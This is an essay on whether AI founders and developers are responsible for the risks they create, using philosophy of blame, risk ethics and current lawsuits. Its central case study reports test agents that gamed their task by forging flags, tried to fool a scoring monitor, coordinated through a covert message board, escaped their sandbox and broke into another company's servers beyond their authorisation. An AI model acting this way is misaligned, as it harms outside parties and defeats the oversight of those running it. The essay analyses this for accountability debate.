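# Responsibility of AI Founders and Developers for the Risks They Create, and the Case for Stopping Them Before Harm Occurs

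## What does it mean to hold someone responsible for a risk?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In May 2023 the chief executives of all three signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies have kept building more capable systems. Critics say that people who knowingly create such a danger should answer for it, and some add that somebody should stop them before harm occurs. Defenders reply that the danger is speculative, that the benefits are large, or that less careful people would build the same systems anyway. The dispute involves moral philosophy, politics and several branches of law, and people on every side use "responsible" to mean different things.

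### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose the brakes of a bakery's delivery van fail on a hill and the van crushes a parked car. The driver is responsible in the sense that the driver's trip caused the crash, but the driver had no way of knowing about the brakes. Most people would blame the bakery's mechanic, who signed the inspection form without checking the brakes. The owner of the parked car will send the bill to the bakery, because in most legal systems an employer pays for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. The depot manager, whose job is to keep unsafe vans off the road, was already responsible for that van before the crash and will still be responsible for the other vans tomorrow.

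Calling someone responsible can mean that they caused an outcome, are to blame for it, are legally liable for it (the law can make them pay, make them stop or punish them), or have a duty to prevent it. Each claim needs its own evidence. On the usual view, blame depends on what a person knew or should have known and on whether they could have acted otherwise. Liability depends on what the relevant law requires, and under strict liability a defendant must pay for harm they caused even if they took all reasonable care. A duty to prevent harm can come from a job, a promise, or control over something dangerous.

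People arguing about AI companies often shift from one of these senses to another. "Nobody told the model to do that" is a point about cause and perhaps about blame, but it doesn't affect the duty to prevent harm. A chief executive who announces "I take full responsibility" could be admitting fault or promising repairs, but may well be doing neither in a way a court would recognise.

### A harm that has happened and a harm that might

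If the same van drove for a week on the same bad brakes and reached every address safely, nobody would have caused a crash or have a crushed car to sue over. But the mechanic would have behaved exactly as before, and the manager would have failed in the same duty. Many people would still blame the mechanic less than if the van had crashed. Philosophers call this puzzle moral luck, and they disagree about whether the difference in blame is defensible.

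In both weeks the mechanic imposed a risk, meaning that he exposed other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm came about. We judge the decision to impose a risk by what the person knew, or should have known, at the time. Lawyers grade such decisions by state of mind. If the mechanic forgot to look at the brakes, he was negligent, because he failed to take the care a reasonable person would take. If he saw the worn pads and signed anyway, he was reckless, because he knowingly ran a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

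The outcome of a risky decision is a bad guide to whether the decision was good, especially when the chance of harm is small. If each run of a dangerous test carries a 1% chance of a serious accident, a company could do fifty runs and still have about a 60% chance of no accidents (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). Its managers might sincerely take that record as proof that the test is safe.

Responsibility for a risk also differs from responsibility for a harm because there is still time for preventive intervention, meaning action to stop a developer from creating the danger before anyone gets hurt. Blame and compensation after a harm come too late to protect the victim. For the worst outcomes that AI executives themselves describe, preventive intervention may be the only kind of accountability possible, since a large enough catastrophe would leave no courts and nobody to compensate.

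### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own, step by step, with tools such as a command line. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for the AI evaluator METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI going through the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

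OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software through one specified flaw and bring back a string of data, the "flag", as proof. Tens of thousands of agents ran in parallel, each in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment that should have kept it off the internet and away from the other agents. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

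Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They could all reach Artifactory, a store of software packages, and on 8 July one agent found that it could create folders there whose names other agents would see. It used a folder name to ask for help. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

Within hours they had worked out how to forge the flag for any task. But their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject a forged flag, so they tried to fool the scorer. That effort led to the break-in. OpenAI had never implemented the transcript check, so the forged flags would have passed anyway.

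On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it uploaded a rigged dataset that made a Hugging Face server return unrelated files, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own commands on the company's machines. About 700 agents took part in the attack. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

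Wijk and colleagues looked at motive, meaning the purpose an agent wrote down before acting, in 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. They found that 97 gave information about the scorer, or access to it, as a reason. AI software classified the reasons, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. They also found strong evidence that agents recognised such behaviour as unintended. One wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

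No employee instructed the agents to attack anyone, so the case raises the worry of a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame. The size of the gap depends a good deal on what people at OpenAI knew beforehand. The evidence on this comes mainly from the company itself, because the outside investigators had agreed not to examine its safeguards or its handling of the incident.

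According to OpenAI, agents in training had been leaving each other notes in Artifactory since mid-May, and around 26 May an internal team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access. On 26 June agents seized administrator rights over Artifactory. A security tool raised an alarm the next day. Staff traced the alarm to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network, and the on-call responders advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory offline. Responders then found the compromise, blocked the weaknesses they knew of and switched to a fresh installation. Testing resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents got back onto the internet through a different weakness.

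OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response had not grasped the significance of the message board at that point. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alarm alerted OpenAI to agents inside its own systems. The two companies did not realise that they were probably investigating the same event until 20 July, when OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and called Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public the next day.

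California's account is harsher. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state filed on 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escape in the preceding weeks. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it obstructed the state's investigation. No court has ruled on these allegations. The two accounts conflict on how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI's report, its own alarm of 19 July led its staff to Hugging Face.

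OpenAI's reply, as quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), is that the suit singles it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of similar incidents across the major AI companies, and Anthropic had reported agents escaping their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. This supports OpenAI's complaint that it is being treated unfairly, but it also weakens any claim that the incident was unforeseeable. If the whole industry had watched agents escape their test environments, it is harder for any one company to call the next escape a surprise.

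### Who decides what in an AI company

A founder decides to start the company, sets its purpose and usually determines how it is owned and controlled. The chief executive, who is often also a founder, decides how much money and computing power go to new models, how much go to safety work, and when a model is ready for release. The board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Investors rarely have a say in a particular test, but they supply the money and expect a return, and some bargain for board seats or voting rights. Safety staff test models and write recommendations, but they can halt anything only if the board or the executives have given them the power to do so.

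Deployers and users are outside the company. Deployers are businesses that build a finished model into their own products, and users are the people who type in the requests. Both act after the model is released. They can misuse it or guard against its faults, but they had no part in deciding to create it.

A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI's commercial company, and outsiders have also imposed conditions on it. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relying on Politico's reporting, describes a binding agreement from the company's 2025 restructuring that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

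Deployers and users played no part in launching the July tests. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and that only a small number of its staff used. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model. This error matters because checks tied to a product's release do nothing about a danger that arises in testing. Somebody at OpenAI chose to switch off the usual safeguards during the test, and somebody approved the restart on 7 July. The company had a serious reason for switching off the safeguards, which was to learn what its models could do at full strength and therefore what protections they would need.

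On-call staff made the most striking decision on record when they advised on 27 June letting the run continue. That makes it harder to blame executives, because an executive who never heard about the alarm cannot have chosen to ignore it. But executives did have some say over who was on call, what those staff had authority to stop and which alarms were reported to senior management, and the duty to prevent covers those choices. Published accounts do not establish what OpenAI's founders or its chief executive, Sam Altman, knew in those weeks.

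### The legal tools, before and after harm

Two of the main legal tools apply mostly after someone has suffered harm. One is the tort claim, in which the injured person or their family sues for damages, which is money to make up for the loss. They have to prove that the defendant caused the harm and, unless strict liability applies, was at fault. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) lists such cases, including claims for wrongful death, on behalf of teenagers and adults whom chatbots allegedly harmed.

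A criminal charge, by contrast, normally comes from the state, which seeks punishment and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. That usually includes proving a guilty state of mind, such as recklessness. Criminal law sometimes punishes people for creating a risk even when no harm results. For example, a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still committed an offence.

An injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it, can come earlier. In an unrelated complaint against the carmaker Hyundai, the California Attorney General said the state can seek an order against anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition. California is now using the same unfair competition law, among other statutes, against OpenAI. In practice, states tend to ask for injunctions to prevent a second harm, after the first has given them evidence to show a judge.

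One lawsuit can combine several of these. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, and its demands include damages, an injunction and civil penalties (fines that need no criminal conviction) of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable for his conduct "as founder and CEO". California's complaint is against two OpenAI organisations and unnamed others, and it names no founder or executive.

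Regulation is designed to work before harm occurs. A legislature or agency sets rules for every developer, such as compulsory testing, licences or reports to the government, and can penalise a company that breaks them even if nobody was hurt. What these rules cover depends on their details. On 23 July 2026 two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the Hugging Face break-in as an example. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government order. They would also have to report serious events, including loss of control, but only those that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began inside a structured test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it.

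## Can anyone be blamed for what a learning system does unexpectedly?

Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face, and no published account shows that anyone there expected it. People generally accept two excuses for causing harm, "I couldn't help it" and "I couldn't have known", and the makers of a learning system could offer both. Philosophers turn these excuses into two conditions of blame. Under the control condition, you are to blame for an outcome only if you could have avoided it. Under the knowledge condition, you must also have known what your action might lead to, or been able to find out. The driver of the bakery van met neither condition once the brakes failed.

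### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that machines which learn put their makers in much the same position as that driver. He begins with ordinary machines, which don't learn and come with a specification. Whoever runs such a machine according to the manual controls it and is responsible for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible instead. Someone who burns down their house with a candle has only themselves to blame, but if the candle explodes they can blame the candle maker.

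A learning machine keeps changing after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines an office tower whose lifts learn the building's traffic by trial and error. One day they leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting and somebody loses a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lifts will approach the best possible waiting times in the long run, but it couldn't have predicted this wait because the lifts had been adjusting their own settings since installation.

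Matthias argues that programmers lose control gradually. A programmer writes every line of ordinary software and can find and fix every error. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can simply read, so its designers have to test it and watch what it does. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, so its designer has to allow mistakes. An autonomous agent may also be out of its designer's sight when something goes wrong.

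His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to blame a person for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it, and control requires being able to predict it.
2. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict or control its behaviour in detail.
3. So it is unjust to blame either of them when it does something unexpected.
4. Society could refuse to use such machines, but it needs them for jobs that simpler machines can't do.
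5. So there will be harms for which no one is responsible.

Matthias thinks it is sometimes acceptable to have nobody to blame. If a technician on Earth drives a Mars rover into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay, society accepts the loss. Having nobody to blame is harder to accept in another of his examples, where a robot dog learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child.

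Matthias's argument is narrower than people sometimes assume. In a footnote, he allows that the lift manufacturer might still be responsible for selling lifts of this type without properly advertising their dangers, though he calls this "a different point". That kind of responsibility is close to the main issue for a frontier developer, because critics mostly object to the decision to build and run the systems. The fourth step of his argument also concerns lifts, medical diagnosis and planetary exploration, and it doesn't follow that society needs any given experiment at an AI company.

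Developers now usually fix a language model's weights before they release it, which gives them a testing stage that the lifts in Matthias's tower never had. The weights are still hard to interpret, however. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) notes that we can say a model tends to give some kind of answer, but can't easily say why it produced a particular word.

### The problem of many hands

Even when several people together could have predicted a harm, it may be hard to find one person who should have. *Accountability for large language models in health care* opens with a patient who follows a chatbot's advice on how urgently to seek care and is harmed by a late diagnosis. Each party has a plausible defence: the clinician didn't write the advice, the health authority had approved the chatbot for a less risky purpose, and the vendor had disclaimed clinical liability.

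When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to blame any one of them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. A person's contribution may be too small to justify blame, as when hundreds of people each supply a little code or data and the harm would have happened without any one of them. A contributor may also know too little to be blamed, because each person sees only their own part. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) extends the problem to teams of AI agents. An agent may be acting on the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and messages from other agents at once, so it is difficult to tell whose instruction led to the act.

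Having played only a small part seems to be a weaker excuse than not knowing. If ten managers approve a release knowing it has a dangerous fault, none of them can escape blame by pointing to the other nine. Ignorance is a better excuse, but people in a company are often ignorant because somebody decided who would receive which reports. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* attributes responsibility gaps to the way people structure delegation rather than to complexity. Mihaela Constantinescu and Muel Kaptein approached the subject from business ethics in 2025 and wrote of many agents, levels and interactions. On an account like theirs, you would look at the engineer, the team, the company and the dealings between them before concluding that nobody is to blame.

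Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, goes further and argues that the AI responsibility gap reduces to the problem of many hands or to collective agency. If that is right, AI executives have much the same excuses as executives in any other large industry.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm, and tracing blame back

Matthias's second step is most plausible when "predict" means predicting the exact event. People often foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the instance. The owner of a dog that bites can't say which visitor it will bite next, but we still hold the owner accountable. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (2025), a post on the Blog of the APA, applies this idea to AI. It lists failures that people in the field already know about, such as chatbots confidently making things up and systems struggling when the world differs from their training data, and argues that anyone who knows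 about such failures has a duty to watch for them and respond.

Matthias considered a version of this reply and rejected it. He wrote that knowing 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance is no guarantee against errors, and so doesn't help to assign responsibility. This seems right about the one bad lift, provided the manufacturer chose a reasonable design, but wrong about the choice to run lifts of that design. Suppose one AI agent in a thousand tries to break out of its test environment. A developer who runs ten thousand of them can't say which ones will try, but if they act independently, the chance that none will is about 1 in 22,000 (0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045), so the developer knows enough to be held responsible for starting the run.

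It is hard to decide how broad a "kind" of harm should be. A definition as broad as "something goes wrong" makes every harm foreseeable, while one as narrow as "a dataset is rigged on a particular Saturday in July" makes none foreseeable. One sensible test is whether developers could foresee enough to identify a precaution. Developers who know that agents look for ways out of a sandbox know to secure it, even if they can't predict what the agents would do outside.

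Philosophers also trace blame back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we blame the driver for setting off drunk. *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024) reports that Johannes Himmelreich and Deborah Johnson reply to Matthias in the same way, arguing that whoever deploys a machine that is "predictably unpredictable" could have chosen not to. It also reports the usual answer, that as such machines become more useful and safer overall, refusing to use them means giving up those benefits.

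That answer works well for a driverless car that crashes much less often than human drivers do. But then it gives the company a justification for deploying the car. If the justification holds, nobody did wrong when the rare crash comes, and if it doesn't, the company is to blame for deploying the car. Neither case leaves a gap in responsibility. Tracing blame to an earlier choice does have limits, though, because the choice counts against a person only if they could foresee that kind of harm when they made it. It's therefore much easier to trace blame to last week's decision to restart a test than to a founder's decision, years before, to start a company.

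### The company as the one to blame

Even if no employee knew enough, perhaps the company did. Christian List has argued that organisations can be agents in their own right. A company has procedures for gathering information, setting aims and acting on them, and these procedures outlast any particular employee. It can therefore have had both the warning and the power to act on it when no single employee had both.

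This largely answers the problem of many hands, but it leaves two worries. The first is that no particular person is punished. Vallor and Vierkant imagine an autonomous vehicle that drives through a homeless camp to avoid a traffic jam, and they doubt that a corporate fine would satisfy the victims or restore trust if no individual took any blame. The second is that executives could use the company to escape blame. They shouldn't be able to, since they design the procedures through which the company learns and decides.

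Vallor and Vierkant think philosophers have worried too much about knowledge and control. People often misunderstand their own motives and act on influences they don't notice, yet we still hold one another responsible. Vallor and Vierkant justify this by its effects, because people tend to become more careful when someone they have hurt confronts them. They think the real gap in AI is one of vulnerability, since the people inside a large organisation rarely have to face those its systems harm. This explains well why the usual practices work badly on large companies, but it doesn't excuse the individuals, and a court or an angry public can sometimes make them face the victims.

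### A gap in control

*Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* lists Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp among several philosophers who challenge or deny the existence of responsibility gaps. They argue that some harms are nobody's fault, as with the Mars rover, and that we can blame the rest on the designers, manufacturers or regulators who let a machine operate with too little control. They call the real problem a control gap, meaning that a machine has less control over its behaviour than it morally ought to have, given the risks. Veluwenkamp's *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the usual concept defective and replaces it with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments", which separate problems of knowledge from problems of control.

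The change of name changes the remedy. If the trouble is a lack of responsible people, the natural remedy is to appoint somebody to take the blame. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, notes that gaps can make it hard for people to get compensation, or even an apology or an explanation. A designated person might help with that, but wouldn't make the machine safer. If the trouble is a lack of control, the developer should add control or keep the machine switched off. But Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's definition alone can't settle how much control is enough, because that depends on how much risk a developer may impose on other people.

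### Making the AI itself answerable

List's comparison also suggests that if an organisation can be responsible without being human, an AI system might be too. That would close the gap without the need to blame a human. Most writers on the subject think current systems lack the moral understanding that responsibility requires.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, sets that dispute aside. It treats legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can grant piece by piece when useful, whether or not the recipient is conscious. Its main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If the agent then harms someone, there is nobody to sue. The paper notes that maritime law has dealt with a similar problem. When a ship causes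 damage and its owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim.

They suggest that AI agents could register before doing business, hold money or insurance to cover damage they might do, and lose their registration if they misbehave. They take the idea of a fund from the Roman *peculium*, money that a slave owner set aside for a slave to trade with. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund.

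That cap is also worrying, because a company that could put a risky agent into a separate legal person with little money would keep the profits and leave victims with only what was in the account. Leibo and colleagues recognize a similar imbalance today, since an owner may escape liability by arguing that it didn't control or foresee the agent's decisions. They would still pursue a human operator where one can be found, and they assume that the companies supplying the underlying models already behave as they should. The proposal is therefore a serious answer for orphaned agents, but it barely addresses frontier developers, which can be identified and sued.

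Punishing software also has practical problems, since an agent could copy itself and return under new credentials. Krook considers holding agents criminally responsible but finds the idea unsatisfying, and would rather criminal law apply to the people and companies around them. An essay on AIhub argues that calling a system a moral agent because it can work unsupervised gives its makers a way to deflect responsibility.

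### What 272 experts thought

People who study AI risk mostly assign responsibility for addressing it to developers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in rounds where participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and may then revise their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025. The experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each of 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). They rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

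Developers of general-purpose AI received a median responsibility score of 4 or 5 on nearly all 24 risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received the same on most of them. Members of the public who are affected by AI without necessarily using it received 2 or 3 on most risks, although the panel rated them and users as the most vulnerable. The experts agreed closely about developers on most risks, especially misuse and the safety of the systems themselves, with more than 60% choosing the median score and at least 90% within a point of it. They agreed less about who was moderately responsible. The paper is also slightly inconsistent about users, describing them in one place as at most moderately responsible and in another as bearing moderate to high responsibility.

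The experts were asked who should deal with a risk, not who was to blame for it, and they gave a single score for three different things: an actor's obligation to lead, its skills and resources, and its contribution to the harm. A fire brigade would score well on the first two for a fire it didn't start, so a high score doesn't show that developers are to blame. Agreement among specialists in AI risk also doesn't make a moral judgement correct. Saeri and colleagues say that disagreement over responsibility is "largely normative", meaning that it depends on values, such as how much weight to give to distant causes, and more data wouldn't settle it. The sample may also overrepresent people who are worried about AI, since some participants volunteered, and 79% came from Europe or North America.

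The study is more useful on the knowledge condition. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5% if organisations and governments take no new precautions. A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The true figure may be much lower, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher estimates than proven forecasters do. But after such a catastrophe, a developer could hardly claim that nobody had considered the risk.

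### Back to Hugging Face

Matthias's argument best fits the agents' individual actions in the July break-in. No human could have read all the agents' messages as they appeared, or guessed where they would lead. But OpenAI's staff didn't need to control each step, because they could have stopped the run after the alarm of 27 June.

OpenAI's best defence is probably that it could not have foreseen an attack on another company. Before July its staff had seen agents get out onto the internet and take over a system inside OpenAI but, as far as the published accounts show, not attack another company. This defence has some force for the decision of 27 June, but less for the restart on 7 July, when OpenAI again set agents to work on breaking into software, with the usual safeguards off, after earlier agents had found a way out. An attack on an outsider is not a surprising next step once such agents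 reach the internet. In OpenAI's favour, its staff had tried to close the known holes before the restart, and it's easy to underrate that effort now that we know it failed. Whether it was enough depends on how likely another escape looked on 7 July and on what would have been lost by waiting.

Legal personhood for the agents would have added nothing here, because everyone knows whose agents they were. Some of them wrote that they were going beyond what the user had authorised. Blaming them for that wouldn't clear OpenAI, since two parties can both be to blame for the same harm.

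The problem of many hands is the more serious obstacle. Between them, the team that found the message board, the on-call responders and the leaders in charge of incident response had most of the warning they needed. This makes a fairly strong case for blaming the company and a much weaker one for blaming any particular employee. The case against an individual would depend on what the people who handled the June alarm had heard about the discovery in May, and on who had decided they could let the run continue.

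## Is it wrong to expose everyone to a risk of catastrophe without their consent?

Even if OpenAI's staff could have foreseen, when they restarted the test on 7 July, that an agent might attack another company, that alone wouldn't make the restart wrong. Every driver can foresee that they might kill a pedestrian, but hardly anyone thinks that everyone should stop driving. Whether it is wrong to impose a risk seems to depend on how large the risk is, what it is for, who benefits and whether anybody asked the people in danger. Philosophers have struggled to turn these considerations into a rule, even for risks much smaller than the ones AI executives describe.

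### Russian roulette and toast

*Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith, 2024) begins with someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour. The chamber is empty, and the neighbour never finds out. If our only right were a right not to be harmed, the player would have violated no right. Yet a bystander could justifiably have used force to stop the game, and few people would object if the state punished the player.

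One obvious repair is to add a right that others not put us at risk. But there is some tiny chance that your toaster will start a fire that kills the person next door, so a right against every risk would forbid making toast, and driving, and most of what people do all day. Holm, in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two ways to avoid this result. We could say that the right covers only risks above some threshold. Or we could let people override the right for good reasons and make them pay compensation when they do. (Robert Nozick thought that the state may owe compensation in the other direction too, to people it forbids to do something risky.)

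Smith gives a counterexample to the view that imposing a risk is permissible if its probability is below some threshold. Suppose someone puts one bullet in one of 100,000 six-shooters, picks a gun at random, spins the cylinder and fires at a neighbour. The chance of death is 1 in 600,000, so a threshold of 1 in 500,000 would permit this, yet it seems plainly wrong. Thresholds also give bad results when many people are exposed. In a case Smith takes from David McCarthy, a man can dump poison in a pond, with a 1-in-1,000 risk to one neighbour, or in a river, with a 1-in-a-million risk to each of a million people downstream. A threshold between those two numbers would permit the river but not the pond, although the chance of harming somebody by using the river is about 63%. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* adds that nobody has found a credible way to derive such a threshold.

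An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would differ from the river case, because each person's risk of dying would be as high as the risk of the catastrophe itself. A 1% chance of it would put each person at ten times the risk that the pond posed to the neighbour. So a developer could hardly argue that each person's share of the risk was too small to matter.

McCarthy thinks every risk infringes a right, but that a good enough reason can justify the infringement. Smith objects that a right is weak if someone's wish for toast can outweigh it. McCarthy says low-risk roulette is so much worse than making toast because the roulette player intends to create the danger. Smith replies with a player whose toaster is broken and who fires the gun only because someone has offered him toast for doing it. This player doesn't care whether he creates a danger, but his act is hardly better than the original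 player's.

Smith thinks the word "risk" covers both the probability of a harm and how normal it would be for the harm to occur. If a toaster burned down the house next door, we would look for an explanation, such as a wiring fault. If the revolver fired, there would be nothing to explain, because a loaded chamber came up. On this view, it matters whether an AI catastrophe would be a freak event. An agent escaping its test environment now needs little explanation, which counts against developers. But a long chain of further events would have to follow for such an escape to kill everybody, and people disagree about how surprising those events would be.

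In Judith Thomson's example of a reasonable risk that turns out badly, a woman turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death (discussed in Zimmerman 2006, *Risk, Rights, and Restitution*). Thomson held that the woman was permitted to turn on the stove and also that she ought not to have caused the death. Zimmerman argues that these can't both be true, and rejects the second. If Thomson is right, a developer could run a test for good reasons and still have done something it ought not to have done to the people the test harmed. That might be a reason to compensate them, but it wouldn't help the developer decide beforehand whether to run the test.

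### Eighty million expected deaths

One way to decide beforehand whether a risk is acceptable is to calculate the expected value of taking it, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose, for illustration, that a new AI system has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million. Under this test, the developer may still go ahead if the expected benefits are greater than the expected harm.

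Medicine is the most obvious benefit that could be large enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. AI that ended those deaths would save 80 million lives in just under 16 months. So on a simple count of lives, the 1% risk would be worth running if it brought such an AI forward by more than 16 months. If the AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, it would have to arrive about 13 years sooner.

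Protection against other catastrophes might also be enough. Imagine that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats together have a 3% chance of wiping out humanity, and that the AI would halve that chance. The developer would then add a 1% risk of extinction and remove a 1.5% risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued partly along these lines when he said he would accept up to a 2% chance that AI development causes human extinction. He calls the highest chance a person would accept their "Faust parameter".

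Counting future generations makes the loss far greater. Olle Häggström's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) cites Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10^16 possible future people, 1% of whom would be 100 trillion. Sixteen months of medicine can't offset a loss that size, but protection against other causes of extinction still could, because it would save the same future people. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the one-off danger of launching an advanced AI against these continuing dangers. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and added that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles.

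Many people dislike expected value as a complete test because it implies that a small pleasure, such as slightly better films, could in principle outweigh 80 million deaths if enough people enjoyed it. But as Smith says, no amount of fun for onlookers would justify playing Russian roulette on a sleeping man, and it's hard to see why more onlookers or a more destructive weapon should change that. Saving lives is a different kind of reason, and any serious defence of running the risk has to depend on it.

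The 1% figure is also invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the real risk. Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* notes that experts have been wrong before, and that for an outsider the chance that they are wrong again may be a dominant part of the danger. Häggström reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once put the risk at 10 to 25%. If that means the risk of killing everyone, even the lower figure implies 800 million expected deaths. A developer who believes that others would build the same system anyway will count only the risk that its own work adds, but that belief needs to be justified separately.

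### From the Trinity test to GPT-4

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, asks you to imagine a taxi driver who reaches an opening bridge and offers to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. In August 2025, just before OpenAI released GPT-5, Häggström argued that Sam Altman had an even stronger duty to hold back than the driver, because nobody knew the probability of disaster, eight billion lives were at stake, and the driver had at least asked the passengers. He is right that asking matters. But advanced AI may offer much more than five saved minutes, so the size of the stakes counts in favor of going ahead as well as against it.

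He finds one precedent for a decision to risk all life on Earth. Before the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the problem and judged ignition very unlikely, but they ended their report by saying that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable". The project went ahead, and we now know the atmosphere couldn't have caught fire.

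Häggström sees a parallel to this in the technical report on GPT-4, which OpenAI published in 2023. OpenAI released the model after writing that it was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources without human help, and that further research was needed to characterise such risks fully.

The two cases are only partly parallel. Häggström's reference list dates the physicists' report to 1946, the year after the test, so the report's last sentence can't show what the project's leaders had read when they ordered it. The physicists' doubts also concerned the end of life on Earth, while OpenAI's concerned an ability that could contribute to a catastrophe but not cause one alone. In both cases, though, a small group decided for everybody while its own experts still considered the question open.

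Häggström's stronger point is that the risk would be repeated. Someone who accepts a 2% risk of extinction for one model will presumably accept it for the next model, and for rival companies' models. If the risks are independent, 35 releases at 2% each give about a 51% chance of extinction (1 − 0.98^35). A limit on acceptable risk therefore has to cover the whole series of releases, which no single company controls.

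He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and that their current tests can't show this. No finite set of tests covers everything a model will meet in use, and a clever model may hide its abilities from the testers. Testers also have to run a model before they know whether running it is safe. The Hugging Face break-in illustrates this last problem, because the harm came from a test.

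### Can eight billion people consent?

A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient does wrong even if the odds are good and the patient recovers. The obvious complaint against AI developers is that they do something similar to the whole world. But informed consent in medicine gives each patient a veto, and if everyone had a veto over every large project, nobody could build an airport. Hansson thinks we shouldn't use the term "informed consent" for anything weaker than a veto, because people who lose a vote can't opt out.

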